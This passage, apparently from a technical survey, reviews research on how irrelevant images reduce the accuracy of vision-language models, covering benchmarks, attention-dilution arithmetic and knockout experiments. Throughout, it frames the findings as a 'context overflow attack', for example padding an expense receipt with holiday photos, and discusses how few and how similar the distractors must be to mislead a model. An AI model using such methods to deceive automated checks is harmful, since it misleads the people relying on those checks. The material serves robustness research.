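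Vohra and Xu also asked vision-language models 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, including everyday scenes and aerial images. When they sent each photograph whole, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 68.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the 386 questions whose photographs OpenAI's service accepted. They then sent an overview of each photograph along with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original, which raised accuracy by 11.1 points for Sonnet, 12.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 14.5 for Haiku.

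Part of the gain came from undoing the shrinking. But for 304 of the questions, Claude received the whole photograph at full size, and the tiles still added 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku. The target had as many pixels in the tile as in the whole photograph, but the tile contained less irrelevant content. The gain therefore looks like an effect of clutter, though the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the model also saw the target at least twice and the request as a whole contained more irrelevant content than before.

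When the Claude and Gemini models got a question wrong with the whole photograph but right with the tiles, about half the time both families had chosen the option that the image did not show enough detail, which is a sensible answer. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all these cases, and the Claude models in only 5% to 9%.

People do considerably better than models with small objects, at least when the models are slightly older. On one part of the benchmark in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), people scored 84.92% and GPT-5.2, the best model on the benchmark overall, scored 61.16%. The gap could come from the size of the objects, their surroundings or both.

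### The same target with more around it

Psychologists have long used visual search tests, in which a person looks for one item among others and the experimenter varies the number of others. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) describes two versions. In the easy version, a single feature distinguishes the target, as with a red square among blue squares. In the hard version, only a combination of features distinguishes it, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares.

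In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), the models found the easy targets every time, however many distractors there were. In the hard search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often with more. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) repeated the comparison with 4 to 32 items. Accuracy in the easy search stayed at its maximum. In the hard search, it fell steeply for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and gently for a mid-tier model that was allowed to reason first. People stay close to 98% accurate as the number of items grows, but take longer.

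If the items stay the same size as their number grows, these tests meet the main requirement, because only the clutter changes. They suggest that how closely the clutter resembles the target matters more than how much of it there is. For the receipt, pictures of cats would be like the easy search, and a page of other printed numbers would be like the hard one. However, half of the displays in the 2026 test contain no target, and the model has to decide whether there is one, so some of the errors may be false alarms, which would not count as successful attacks.

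Other studies also find that the kind of distractor matters. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B did worse on photographs with more distractors, unless the target stood out by its color. In a counting test, *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), distractors of the same size and class as the target did more harm than those that had nothing in common with it. One model, InternVL3, did better with distractors than without. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the largest losses when a distractor's meaning conflicts with the target.

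The problem also predates vision-language models. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained image-recognition networks on isolated objects, then tested them with other objects beside the target. The networks made more errors when there were more neighboring objects or when those objects were closer to the target. Adding neighbors to the training images did not solve the problem.

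Current models have faced a much larger experiment. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. Each request included an example of a symbol or object and asked for the position of every copy in an image. The researchers expressed the target's size as the number of visual tokens it spans on each side:

*S* = *m* × *s* / *t*

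Here *m* is the target's width in pixels in the original image, *s* is the factor by which the image is resized, and *t* is the width in pixels of the square that one token covers. For example, a symbol 74 pixels wide on a very large drawing shrinks to about 13 pixels when the whole drawing is resized to fit into 2,500 tokens. With tokens 32 pixels wide, *S* is about 0.4.

This measure let the researchers vary resolution and content separately. With the picture unchanged, Gemini 3.8 found 44%, 54% and 71% of 8-pixel-wide symbols at its three token budgets, from smallest to largest. When the researchers kept *S* constant and added symbols to the canvas, Qwen3-VL found both of 2 symbols but only 22% of 96. Newer models did far better. With 96 symbols, GPT-5.4 found 85% and GPT-5.6 found 99%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57% and Sonnet 5.5 found all of them. GPT-6.1's accuracy did not drop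 even with 324 symbols.

The added symbols were also targets, though, so the model had more to report as well as more to search. A test on architectural drawings comes closer to measuring the effect of irrelevant clutter. Shi and colleagues cut 14 large drawings into tiles and packed eight tiles into a single call to GPT-5.6, without changing the scale. The share of symbols it found fell from 77% to 47%, and the 95% interval for the drop was 16 to 44 points. Half of the packed calls contained four or fewer symbols to report. GPT-5.6 had handled 96 on the artificial canvas, so most of the loss probably comes from other content in the drawings, such as lines and look-alike symbols.

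The researchers also tested the effect of removing surrounding content, by comparing 12 whole artificial images with smaller sections of them at the same *S*. Models found between 6 and 37 percentage points more of the targets in the sections, but the gain was statistically significant for only four of the eight models. Cropping also removes other targets along with the distractors, so this result doesn't completely isolate the effect of irrelevant content.

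Real drawings remain difficult for some of the newest models. On 34 architectural drawings sent whole, GPT-6.1 found 97% of the symbols, Gemini 4 found 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 83%. On mosaics of floor plans, the figures were 63%, 50% and 51%, respectively. Architects needed the lines and look-alikes in these drawings. An attacker could choose more confusing ones, and none of these experiments measures how much further that would lower accuracy.

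## How accuracy falls as irrelevant images are added

Accuracy falls as distractors are added, even when they are sent as separate images and don't shrink the target. To measure how fast it falls, researchers keep the question and the target fixed and add more images from a dataset, without choosing them to make the model fail.

### Up to 35 extra images

The first systematic test was LoCoVQA, a program that Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2024 to add distractors to ordinary image tests. For each question, it combines the target image with others to make a set of 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36. In the composed format, the images form a square grid inside a single picture, so the target may shrink. In the interleaved format, they are separate images in a sequence.

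Most of the distractors resemble the target. They come from the same dataset as the target for OK-VQA, a set of 5,072 open questions that require some general knowledge, and MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. In a third task, the model has to list handwritten digits scattered among photographs that look nothing like digits. Accuracy on this task also fell with more images, though less regularly. Since the similar and dissimilar distractors belong to different tasks, LoCoVQA can't show how much more the similar ones reduce accuracy.

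Sharma and colleagues tested nine models, all now old. The table shows OK-VQA scores for three of them, averaged over the positions of the target.

| Images in total | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mantis (open) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 23.7% | 33.1% | 10.7% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 28.9% | 9.5% |
| 25 | 11.0% | 24.0% | 8.3% |
| 36 | 9.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |

As the number of images rose from 4 to 36, GPT-4V lost well over half of its score and Gemini lost a third. With 36 interleaved images, GPT-4V gave no answer to 425 of the 5,072 questions, which LoCoVQA counts as errors. A user would notice an empty reply, unlike a wrong total on a receipt.

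The decline has the same shape in both formats, so shrinking the images doesn't explain it. This evidence comes mainly from GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5. Sharma and colleagues also list Gemini 1.0, but its statistics for the two formats are identical to three decimal places in every row, which looks more like a copying error than a second result.

Part of the decline may come from questions that no longer have one right answer once other images are added. LoCoVQA replaces a distractor if GPT-4 lists the same object in two of the pictures. In one case, this filter caught two photographs of oranges, one with a question about the plant the fruit grows on and the other with a question about the states that grow it. But the filter only compares objects and doesn't check whether the question fits several pictures. For example, one sample asks "What activity is this?" about a photograph of a person on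 a horse. Every model answered correctly when the photograph was alone. With more pictures, models answered "tennis", "bowling" and "surfing", presumably because other pictures showed those activities, and some answered that it was a photo collage. Those answers are reasonable because the question could refer to any of the pictures, so the sample fails the third condition for a context overflow attack, that the correct answer stays the same. Sharma and colleagues found no shared objects in a sample they checked by hand, but they acknowledge that a few remain and may limit the highest possible score.

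### Why the first distractors do the most harm

Sharma and colleagues found that the scores follow a logarithmic curve:

score ≈ *a* − *b* × log₂ *k*

Here *k* is the total number of images including the target, *a* is the score with the target alone, and *b* is the number of points lost each time *k* doubles. From the table, *b* is about 4.4 points for GPT-4V, 3.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.9 for Mantis, whose score was already low with the target alone.

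On such a curve, the first distractor doubles the number of images from one to two and lowers accuracy by *b* points. The second lowers it by 0.58*b* because it increases the number of images by only half, and the 35th lowers it by 0.04*b*. Five distractors bring the total to 6 images, and 35 bring it to 36. Since 6 is the square root of 36, five distractors lower accuracy exactly half as much as 35 do.

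An attacker can therefore get most of the effect with relatively few images, which are less likely to raise suspicion. Five holiday pictures attached to an expense claim might pass as carelessness, while 35 would look strange. Limiting the number of images also protects less than one might expect, since an operator who accepts at most 10 per request still allows 64% of the loss that 36 would cause.

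On OK-VQA, the curve explains between 96% and 99% of the variation in every model's average score. This is limited evidence for that particular curve, because each fit uses only six points, and other curves that start steep and flatten out would fit nearly as well. On MMStar, the fit was good overall but poor for some groups of questions, and a few open models scored higher with more distractors. Most of these exceptions were below the level of random guessing, so the models had no real ability left for the distractors to harm.

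The formula also fails when there are enough images, because it eventually predicts negative scores. It describes an average over distractors that nobody chose for their effect on the model. If an attacker could send the most confusing images first, accuracy would presumably fall faster at the start, though LoCoVQA doesn't test this.

### One photograph among a hundred

*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) avoids ambiguous questions by identifying the relevant photograph in the question, as in "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?" Exactly one photograph, the "needle", contains a truck, according to the human labels in COCO, the photo collection used. Some distractors contain a dog, so a model that mixes up the pictures can easily give the wrong answer. Half of the correct answers are "yes", and a language model that saw no pictures scored 49.1%.

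Wu and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions with up to 100 photographs each. They compared the models with a "detector oracle", an object-detection program that picks the photograph most likely to contain a truck and then checks it for a dog. The program doesn't have to interpret the question, because the researchers tell it which two objects to look for. They also tried a caption baseline, in which one model describes each photograph separately and a language model answers the question from the descriptions alone.

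| Photographs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Detector oracle | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88.4% | 82.5% | 90.2% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 79.9% | 89.6% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 73.3% | 88.3% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 68.2% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 68.6% | 65.4% | 85.4% | 56.5% |
| 50 | 62.8% | 59.7% | 81.7% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 57.4% | 55.3% | 77.5% | 54.3% |

Gemini was almost as accurate as the detector with one photograph, but 20 percentage points behind with 100. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the raw percentages understate the loss. Gemini's lead over guessing shrank from 38 points to 7, and GPT-4o's from 33 to 5.

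These results are a useful check on the logarithmic curve because they come from a different research group, which used different questions and models. Gemini lost 16.4 points going from 1 photograph to 10, and another 14.5 going from 10 to 100. GPT-4o lost 14.4 and 12.9 points. Nine distractors did slightly more than half the damage of 99, close to what the curve predicts. The curve is less accurate for the first distractor, which lowered Gemini's score by 6.4 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.7. Huynh and colleagues also found a decline on all their test sets, and *More Images, More Problems?*, a 2026 analysis of multi-image failures, reports the same trend.

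The results with captions show how poorly the open models of 2024 handled many images. The model that writes the captions isn't given the question, so it often leaves out the detail that matters, and with one photograph captioning did far worse than most of the models. But it did better than four of the five open models that could still run at 20 photographs, and better than all three that could still run at 50. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle irrelevant text better than vision-language models handle irrelevant images. The comparison somewhat overstates how well captioning worked, because its score at 20 photographs was 56.5%, so by then both it and the open models were close to guessing.

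In a harder version, two or three photographs contain a truck, and the model has to say whether any of them, or all of them, contain a dog. Gemini's score fell from 73.3% with 5 photographs to 67.0% with 100, a much smaller decline than with a single needle. At 100 photographs, it scored higher than on the single-needle questions because some of the harder version's questions need only one of the relevant photographs. For example, one truck photograph with a dog is enough to answer whether any of them contains a dog. The other questions, which require the model to find every relevant photograph, were harder than the single-needle ones. An attacker would therefore probably have less success when several images contain the evidence and any one of them is enough.

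### Where the target is in the sequence

The position of the target image can affect accuracy as much as the number of distractors. With 36 images, GPT-4V scored 15.9% on OK-VQA when the target was in the first quarter of the sequence and 7.0% when it was in the last. This 8.9-point difference is larger than the drop caused by increasing the number of images from 9 to 25. Position hardly mattered for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 23.1% and 21.8% in the same comparison.

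Wu and colleagues found differences of up to 25% between good and bad needle positions, which varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the needle was near the beginning. GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle, a pattern already known in language models as "lost in the middle". With five photographs or fewer, the open models did best when the needle came last, right before the question. With more photographs, Qwen2-VL did better with the needle at the beginning, while other open models still did best with it at the end. These results come from a subset of 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

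An attacker who can't alter the target image may still be able to change its position by placing distractors before or after it. GPT-4V averaged 9.8% over all positions with 36 images, and an attacker who knew to keep the receipt in the last quarter would have lowered accuracy by roughly 3 points compared with random placement. But this requires knowing the model, since the same order would have raised the accuracy of several open models in Visual Haystacks. In the composed format, Sharma and colleagues found no grid position that was consistently worse, at least when the task was to read a single digit.

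### What has changed with newer models

*MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reran the Visual Haystacks questions, together with tasks that hide pictures or sentences in long web pages. It set the length of the input in tokens rather than by number of images. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the average score on these tasks fell from 79.6% to 57.1% for GPT-4o and from 84.7% to 73.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o lost an average of 5.6 points each time the length doubled, and Gemini lost half as much. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell furthest, from 68.3% to 43.1%.

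Even the shortest inputs in this test contain many distractors. By the benchmark's counting rule, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 390 tokens, so an 8,000-token input holds about 20 of them. If the logarithmic curve is right, 20 photographs cause most of the accuracy loss that 100 would, so the loss compared with a single image was probably larger than these figures show.

A later benchmark, *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), asked models to answer Visual Haystacks questions and cite the photograph that supports the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's results were nearly the same wherever the needle was and at every length up to 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 300 photographs. It answered 76.8% correctly overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached that level in the earlier test only with five photographs or fewer, though the tests differ slightly because *MMLongCite*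 also requires citations. The open models did much worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.6% and the larger 72B version 48.0%, about what guessing gives on yes-or-no questions. The 7B model's citations were especially poor when the needle was in the middle of the sequence.

So the decline has become much smaller in at least one family of models. Distractors may still affect Gemini, however. Zhou and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the same questions with the needle alone, and its curve would also be flat if it lost 10 points to the first few distractors and nothing afterwards. They used only 100 questions at each range of lengths, so a difference of 10 points between two ranges could be chance.

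The format still matters for Gemini 3 Pro. When Zhou and colleagues combined every 16 photographs into one large image, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 62.8%, but its citation score hardly changed, from 78.1 to 74.8 out of 100. The model apparently still found the right photograph but could no longer make out its contents clearly. The researchers kept the original resolution when they built the large images, and they attribute the drop to the new arrangement of the visual tokens. Lost resolution is another possible cause, because at Gemini's default limit of about 1,120 tokens per image, each of the 16 photographs would get only about 70. Zhou and colleagues don't say in their description of the test which limit they used. If that is the cause, an attacker would do more harm to this model with a crowded collage than with a long series of separate pictures.

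Zhou and colleagues left out Claude and GPT because of the limits they reported on images per request, 100 for Claude and 50 for GPT. Anthropic now accepts up to 600 for some models, so this reason is partly out of date.

### Tests in which the task grows too

The COHERENCE benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment in Interleaved Multimodal Contexts* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), does cover recent models from all three companies. The model has to put shuffled images back in their places in illustrated documents such as recipes, how-to guides and picture stories. An answer counts as an exact match only if every image is in the right place. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact-match accuracy fell by about 4.5 percentage points for each additional image, and the correlation between the number of images and accuracy was −0.983, a nearly linear decline.

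This is little evidence about distractors, although it looks like strong evidence that more images harm even a frontier model. Every added image is one more for the model to place, and so one more chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model places each image correctly 95% of the time, no matter how many there are. It would get all of them right in 81% of documents with 4 images and 54% of documents with 12, a drop of 3.4 points per added image even though the extra images don't distract it at all.

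The benchmark's other measure, the share of image pairs that the model puts in the right order, supports this reading. A random order would score 50%. Between the documents with the fewest images and those with the most, Gemini's exact-match accuracy fell from 81.3% to 29.1%, but its share of correctly ordered pairs fell only from 92.4% to 79.5%. Exact-match accuracy fell similarly for GPT-5.4, from 78.9% to 34.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.1% to 26.9%.

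The documents differ in type as well as length. Gemini put all of the images back in 80.7% of how-to guides but only 63.6% of picture stories. If the stories tend to have more images, some of the decline comes from the type of document rather than its length. LoCoVQA and Visual Haystacks avoid this problem by using the same questions at every length.

Software agents are a case in between, because their old screenshots are useful at first and later become clutter. *VisGym* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open models on tasks that take many steps, and varied how many earlier steps the models could see. Performance improved with up to about four earlier steps, but was worse with the full history. Some of the older images may still have contained useful information, so this isn't a clean test of distractors either. But it suggests that irrelevant screenshots can build up during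 a long task and lower an agent's performance, even if nobody adds other images.

None of these benchmarks has results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Visual Haystacks would be a good place to start because its questions name the relevant photograph and it includes a condition with no distractors. A researcher could run the same 1,000 questions with 1, 2, 5 and 10 photographs, the range where the older models lost the most accuracy per added image. Those sizes are well within every provider's limits.

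## How distractors interfere inside the model

The simplest explanation for why extra images lower accuracy is attention dilution, in which their tokens take attention away from the target image. Experiments on open models confirm that the target's share of attention falls. They also suggest that content from the distractors enters the model's processing of the question, which can make the answer wrong even after the model has picked the right image.

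### The arithmetic of attention dilution

Suppose the target has *T* tokens, the distractors have *N* tokens in total, and every target token scores *g* higher than every distractor token. The formula that turns scores into weights, called softmax, then gives

target's share = *T*e<sup>*g*</sup> / (*T*e<sup>*g*</sup> + *N*)

With 100 target tokens and a gap of 2, the target weighs as much as 739 distractor tokens, because e² is about 7.39. The target therefore gets about 88% of the total weight when there are 100 distractor tokens, but only about 7% when there are 10,000.

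| Distractor tokens | Target's share with a gap of 2 | Gap needed to keep 88% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 1,500 | 33% | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 6.6 |

To keep a constant share *s*, the gap has to be

*g* = ln(*N*/*T*) + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))

So the gap must grow with the logarithm of the number of distractor tokens. Each tenfold increase in distractors requires the gap to grow by 2.3. This growth is slow, but nothing in the formula makes the gap grow. Each score comes from comparing the contents of two tokens, so a target that scores 2 above the distractors in a short input won't automatically score 6.6 above them in a long one.

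Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a version of this for a single target token and distractors with any scores. To guarantee the target 90% of the attention, its score must exceed every other token's by 9.1 in an input of 1,000 tokens and by 11.4 in an input of 10,000. They also prove that if *m* distractor tokens score within Δ of the target, the target's share is at most 1/(1 + *m*e<sup>−Δ</sup>). For example, 20 tokens within 1 point of the target limit its share to 12% or less, however low the other tokens score.

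This fits the finding from crowded images that look-alikes do more harm than unrelated clutter. A token whose score rises by 2 dilutes the target as much as 7.4 tokens at its original score. An attacker who could find images that score close to the target would therefore need far fewer than one who picks images at random. The experiments in this section did not test this calculation, because their distractors were not chosen by score.

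Reasoning at length before answering doesn't necessarily help the model. Bansal and colleagues point out that the model reads the input through the same attention mechanism when it generates each word of its reasoning, so each word can carry over only as much of the target's content as the model's attention to the target at that step allows. In their text-only tests on code and transaction logs, reasoning helped with short inputs but made almost no difference with long ones.

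Some models multiply attention scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, cite Qwen as an example and show in a simplified model that this is the right rate. With a much smaller factor, attention spreads almost evenly over all tokens, and with a much larger one, each token attends only to itself. Multiplying the scores also multiplies the gaps between them, so a target that already scores highest can keep its advantage in a long input. But a distractor that scores higher than the target gets the same benefit. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover images.

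### Picking the right image doesn't guarantee the right answer

Distractors can make a model fail in two ways. In a selection failure, the model picks the wrong image as the relevant one, such as a holiday picture instead of the receipt. In-context corruption happens when the model has identified the receipt, or the user has pointed it out, but the other pictures still make it give a wrong total.

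Huynh and colleagues designed their experiment to tell these apart. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision) on 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five test sets, with zero to five distractors. Most distractors came from the same source as the target, and all had the target's dimensions. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 with five. The loss was closer to a straight line than to the logarithmic curve from LoCoVQA. Given the drop at one distractor, that curve would predict a drop of only 9.6 points at five.

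The researchers then varied the information the model received about the target. In one condition, the prompt named the relevant image and included an instruction to ignore the others. In another, the model first chose one image as relevant, and the software removed the rest before asking the question again. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with five distractors under each condition. The last column shows how often it chose the right image.

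| Test set | Target alone | Six images | Six images, target named | Only the chosen image | Right image chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR (object sizes) | 87.7% | 67.7% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| What'sUp (positions) | 97.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| CV-Bench (counting, space) | 78.3% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 74.7% | 88.0% |
| MIMIC (counting) | 74.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% | 73.9% | 99.1% |
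| BLINK (perception) | 64.8% | 58.8% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 81.7% |
| Average | 80.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

Naming the target recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points (18%) that Qwen2.5-VL lost. Huynh and colleagues conclude that most of the loss isn't a selection problem.

The 18% figure can be misleading, though, because it averages gains and losses. Naming the target raised accuracy by more than 11 points on CLEVR and What'sUp but lowered it by about 4 points on the other three test sets.

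The wording of the prompt probably caused much of that loss. On CV-Bench with a single distractor, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image 96.3% of the time, so it needed little help finding the target, yet naming the target lowered its accuracy from 74.1% to 66.4%. The share of questions it got right in every order of the answer options fell from 68.6% to 41.7%. The naming prompt also gives different instructions about how to answer, and Huynh and colleagues didn't test it with only the target image, so the wording's separate effect on accuracy is unknown.

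Comparing results within each prompt partly avoids this problem. As distractors increased from one to five, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.5 points with the prompt that named the target. Naming the target reduced the decline on all five test sets. It may therefore help about twice as much as the 18% suggests, or more, but a substantial loss remains.

CLEVR gives the clearest evidence of in-context corruption. Qwen2.5-VL almost always chose the right image there, and the naming prompt did little harm, since accuracy with one distractor was 87.0%. With five distractors and the target named, accuracy was still 8.4 points lower than with the target alone. Removing the distractors recovered nearly all of that loss. Across the five test sets, removing them fully restored accuracy whenever the model had chosen the right image.

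LLaVA-OneVision had much more trouble selecting the right image. With six images, it chose correctly only 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. With four images, it chose the second in 35% to 60% of cases, although the target was equally likely to be in any position. Removing the images it hadn't chosen made its answers worse than keeping them all, because this often removed the target.

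Yet on CLEVR, five distractors lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 20 for Qwen2.5-VL, even though LLaVA-OneVision was much worse at identifying the relevant image. Its preference for the second option may reflect difficulty with the selection question itself, and it may use the relevant image more often than it can identify it. Selection accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is.

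### Where the attention goes

The model produces its answer at the last position of the input, and in Qwen2.5-VL that position takes very little directly from the images. Huynh and colleagues measured its attention on 150 examples from most test sets and 300 from What'sUp, and found that more than 90% went to text. Adding five distractors multiplied the number of image tokens by six but raised the images' average share of attention only from 3.6% to 5.1%, and only the first four layers contributed to the rise. Attention to the question peaked at 46% about halfway through the model, in layer 14 of 28 (numbered from 0).

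The words of the question and the answer options give the images more attention, about 10% to 15%. This total also hardly changes when distractors are added, but the target's share of it falls. Depending on the test set, the target received between 57% and 66% of it with one distractor and between 23% and 39% with five.

The dilution formula roughly predicts one of these results but not the other. If the target's advantage over each distractor stayed the same, its share of the attention on images would fall to between 21% and 28% with five distractors, and the measured shares are similar or somewhat higher. With fixed scores, the images' total share of attention would also grow from about 12% to a third or more, but it doesn't. A formula with fixed scores can't describe the whole model because scores depend on what the tokens contain, which changes as the input passes through the layers.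 In Qwen2.5-VL, added images mostly draw attention away from other images and very little from the text.

These figures are averages over layers and over the attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer. One calculation could still concentrate on the receipt even when the average looks diluted. Researchers have to change the attention to distractors to find out whether it causes wrong answers.

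### How distractors reach the answer

An attention knockout blocks chosen connections by setting their scores to minus infinity, which reduces their weights to zero. Huynh and colleagues applied knockouts to 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with the target alone but not with five distractors. To check for side effects, they also tested knockouts on 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions. The table shows the results for knockouts in layers 9 to 17.

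| Blocked connection | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From everything before an image to that image | 10% | 57% |
| From distractors to the last position only | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the connections from distractors to text repaired nearly half of the broken answers, but blocking only those to the last position, where the answer appears, repaired almost none. So the distractors mostly affect the answer indirectly, as information from the holiday pictures passes into the words of the question and then to the last position. The last position also attends most to the question in the same middle layers, which is consistent with this route. Blocking distractors from the text in layers 0 to 8 repaired 19% of the broken answers, and blocking them in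 layers 18 to 27 repaired 7%.

The 10% in the third row may understate how much mixing between images matters, because that block is much less selective than the others. It stops every image, including the target, from attending to anything before it, including the start of the prompt. Language models often put spare attention on the first token, and cutting off that token may be one reason the block ruined 57% of the correct answers.

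The first two rows allow a fairer comparison. The block in the first row keeps distractor content out of both the text and the target image, and it repaired 9 points more than the block in the second row, which protects only the text. The difference was larger in layers 0 to 8, at 34% against 19%. Content therefore seems to leak between images, mainly in the early layers. *More Images, More Problems?* reports a matching pattern in LLaVA-OneVision, based on 50 inputs. Image tokens attended heavily to other images in the early layers, and mostly to their own image from about the middle of the network onward.

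Even when the researchers cut the distractors off from everything else in all 28 layers, a quarter of the broken answers stayed wrong. The distractors' tokens still take up positions in the input, and the markers between images remain, so the input still has a six-image layout. That may explain some of the remaining errors.

Attention knockouts don't show whether distractors do harm by taking attention from the target or by supplying wrong content. When a knockout sets some attention weights to zero, the softmax redistributes them among the remaining tokens, so the knockout both raises the target's share and removes the distractors' content. A more informative experiment would leave the weights unchanged and remove only the content that the distractors pass on. If that corrected as many answers as the knockout, the attention lost to distractors would matter little.

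Some errors clearly involve wrong content. For example, a weaker signal from the yellow tulips wouldn't by itself explain why Park's model chose a caption with red roses. It is unknown how many of Qwen2.5-VL's errors are of this kind.

### Whether length or content does the damage

Adding images makes the input longer and also brings in new content. The two main studies of this question disagree about which matters more.

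*More Images, More Problems?* attributes the interference to the length of the visual token sequence. It introduces MIMIC, a benchmark built from photographs in which people have marked the objects, so a program can generate questions with exact answers. In the counting task, the model sees several photographs and has to say how many objects of a given kind they contain in total. The researchers gave LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 ten photographs, three of which contained the objects. They then averaged neighboring visual tokens before passing them to the language model, so that the same photographs took up fewer tokens. Reducing the number of tokens by a factor of four to eight improved counting in all three models.

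Averaging also removes detail, which might have helped by making the distractors interfere less. As a control, the researchers shrank the photographs and enlarged them again, which blurred them without changing the number of tokens. Blurring didn't produce the same improvement, so they attribute the gain to the shorter input.

The models may show this gain because they learned mostly from single images and so handle short inputs better. LLaVA-OneVision did best when all ten photographs together took up about as many tokens as one or two normally do. Attention dilution among the images is a less likely explanation, because averaging shortens the target and the distractors by the same factor. If *T* and *N* both shrink to an eighth, the target's share in the formula stays the same.

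In the same counting task, distractors reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy much more when the objects were spread over two photographs. Accuracy fell from 79.0% with 1 distractor to 66.5% with 34 when all the objects were in one photograph. It fell from 75.0% to 12.5% as distractors were added when the objects were spread over two. An employee who asks for the sum of two receipts may therefore be much easier to mislead than one who asks about a single receipt.

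Huynh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing with black images, attributing 76% of the average loss to the distractors' content. The results vary widely across tasks and models. Each cell in the table shows the drop in points with five real distractors, then the drop with five black images.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-OneVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR | 20.0 / 1.7 | 11.6 / 4.3 | 7.3 / −1.4 |
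| What'sUp | 23.0 / 2.6 | 26.3 / 6.8 | 31.7 / 8.8 |
| CV-Bench | 11.5 / 2.9 | 11.1 / 2.2 | 14.0 / 3.0 |
| BLINK | 6.1 / 1.1 | 7.9 / 1.5 | 7.3 / 2.0 |
| MIMIC | 5.2 / 4.0 | 10.9 / 6.1 | 6.2 / 2.2 |

Much of the disagreement disappears in the last row. On MIMIC's own counting questions, black images caused about three quarters of Qwen2.5-VL's loss and more than half of InternVL3's. Length matters more in this task than in the others, at least for those two models. For LLaVA-OneVision, which appears in both studies, content still caused most of the loss.

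The studies also set up the task differently. Huynh and colleagues put all the evidence in one image, offered multiple-choice answers and used at most six images. The experiment with averaged tokens used ten images, three of them relevant, and the model had to produce the number itself. Some of the gain from averaging may come from making it easier to combine evidence from the three relevant images, which a question about one receipt doesn't require.

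The two experiments measure different effects, and both can occur in the same model. The black-image test measures how much harm remains when the distractors' content is removed, while averaging measures how much accuracy improves when the whole input is shortened. For a single target among a handful of images, the black-image test is closer to a context overflow attack, and it suggests that the distractors' content causes most of the harm.

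That doesn't rule out dilution, because a token's content also affects its attention score. If black tokens score far below the target, they take little attention from it however many there are, while a photograph that resembles the target takes a lot. The 76% therefore includes both attention lost to high-scoring distractors and wrong information the model picked up from them. An attacker could exploit either effect. Plain padding looks like a weak choice unless it also lowers the target's resolution.

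### When an irrelevant image replaces the target

Irrelevant images can do harm even when there is no target for them to compete with. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) tests 13 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It replaces the right image with one from another question or with random noise, or removes it.

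| Input | Median accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Right image | 85.4% |
| No image | 40.4% |
| Random noise | 39.0% |
| Irrelevant image | 36.1% |

Twelve of the 13 models were less accurate with an irrelevant image than with no image. The median difference across all 13 was 5.0 points, and the largest was 8.6 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The exception, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, scored 0.2 points higher with the irrelevant image.

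The noise took up as many tokens as the image it replaced, so it works much like the black images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the knockout experiments, noise had no effect compared with no image, while an irrelevant image lowered the score by 5.9 points. This supports the view that an image's content causes most of the drop in this model. For the three smallest models, scores fell more with noise than with an irrelevant image.

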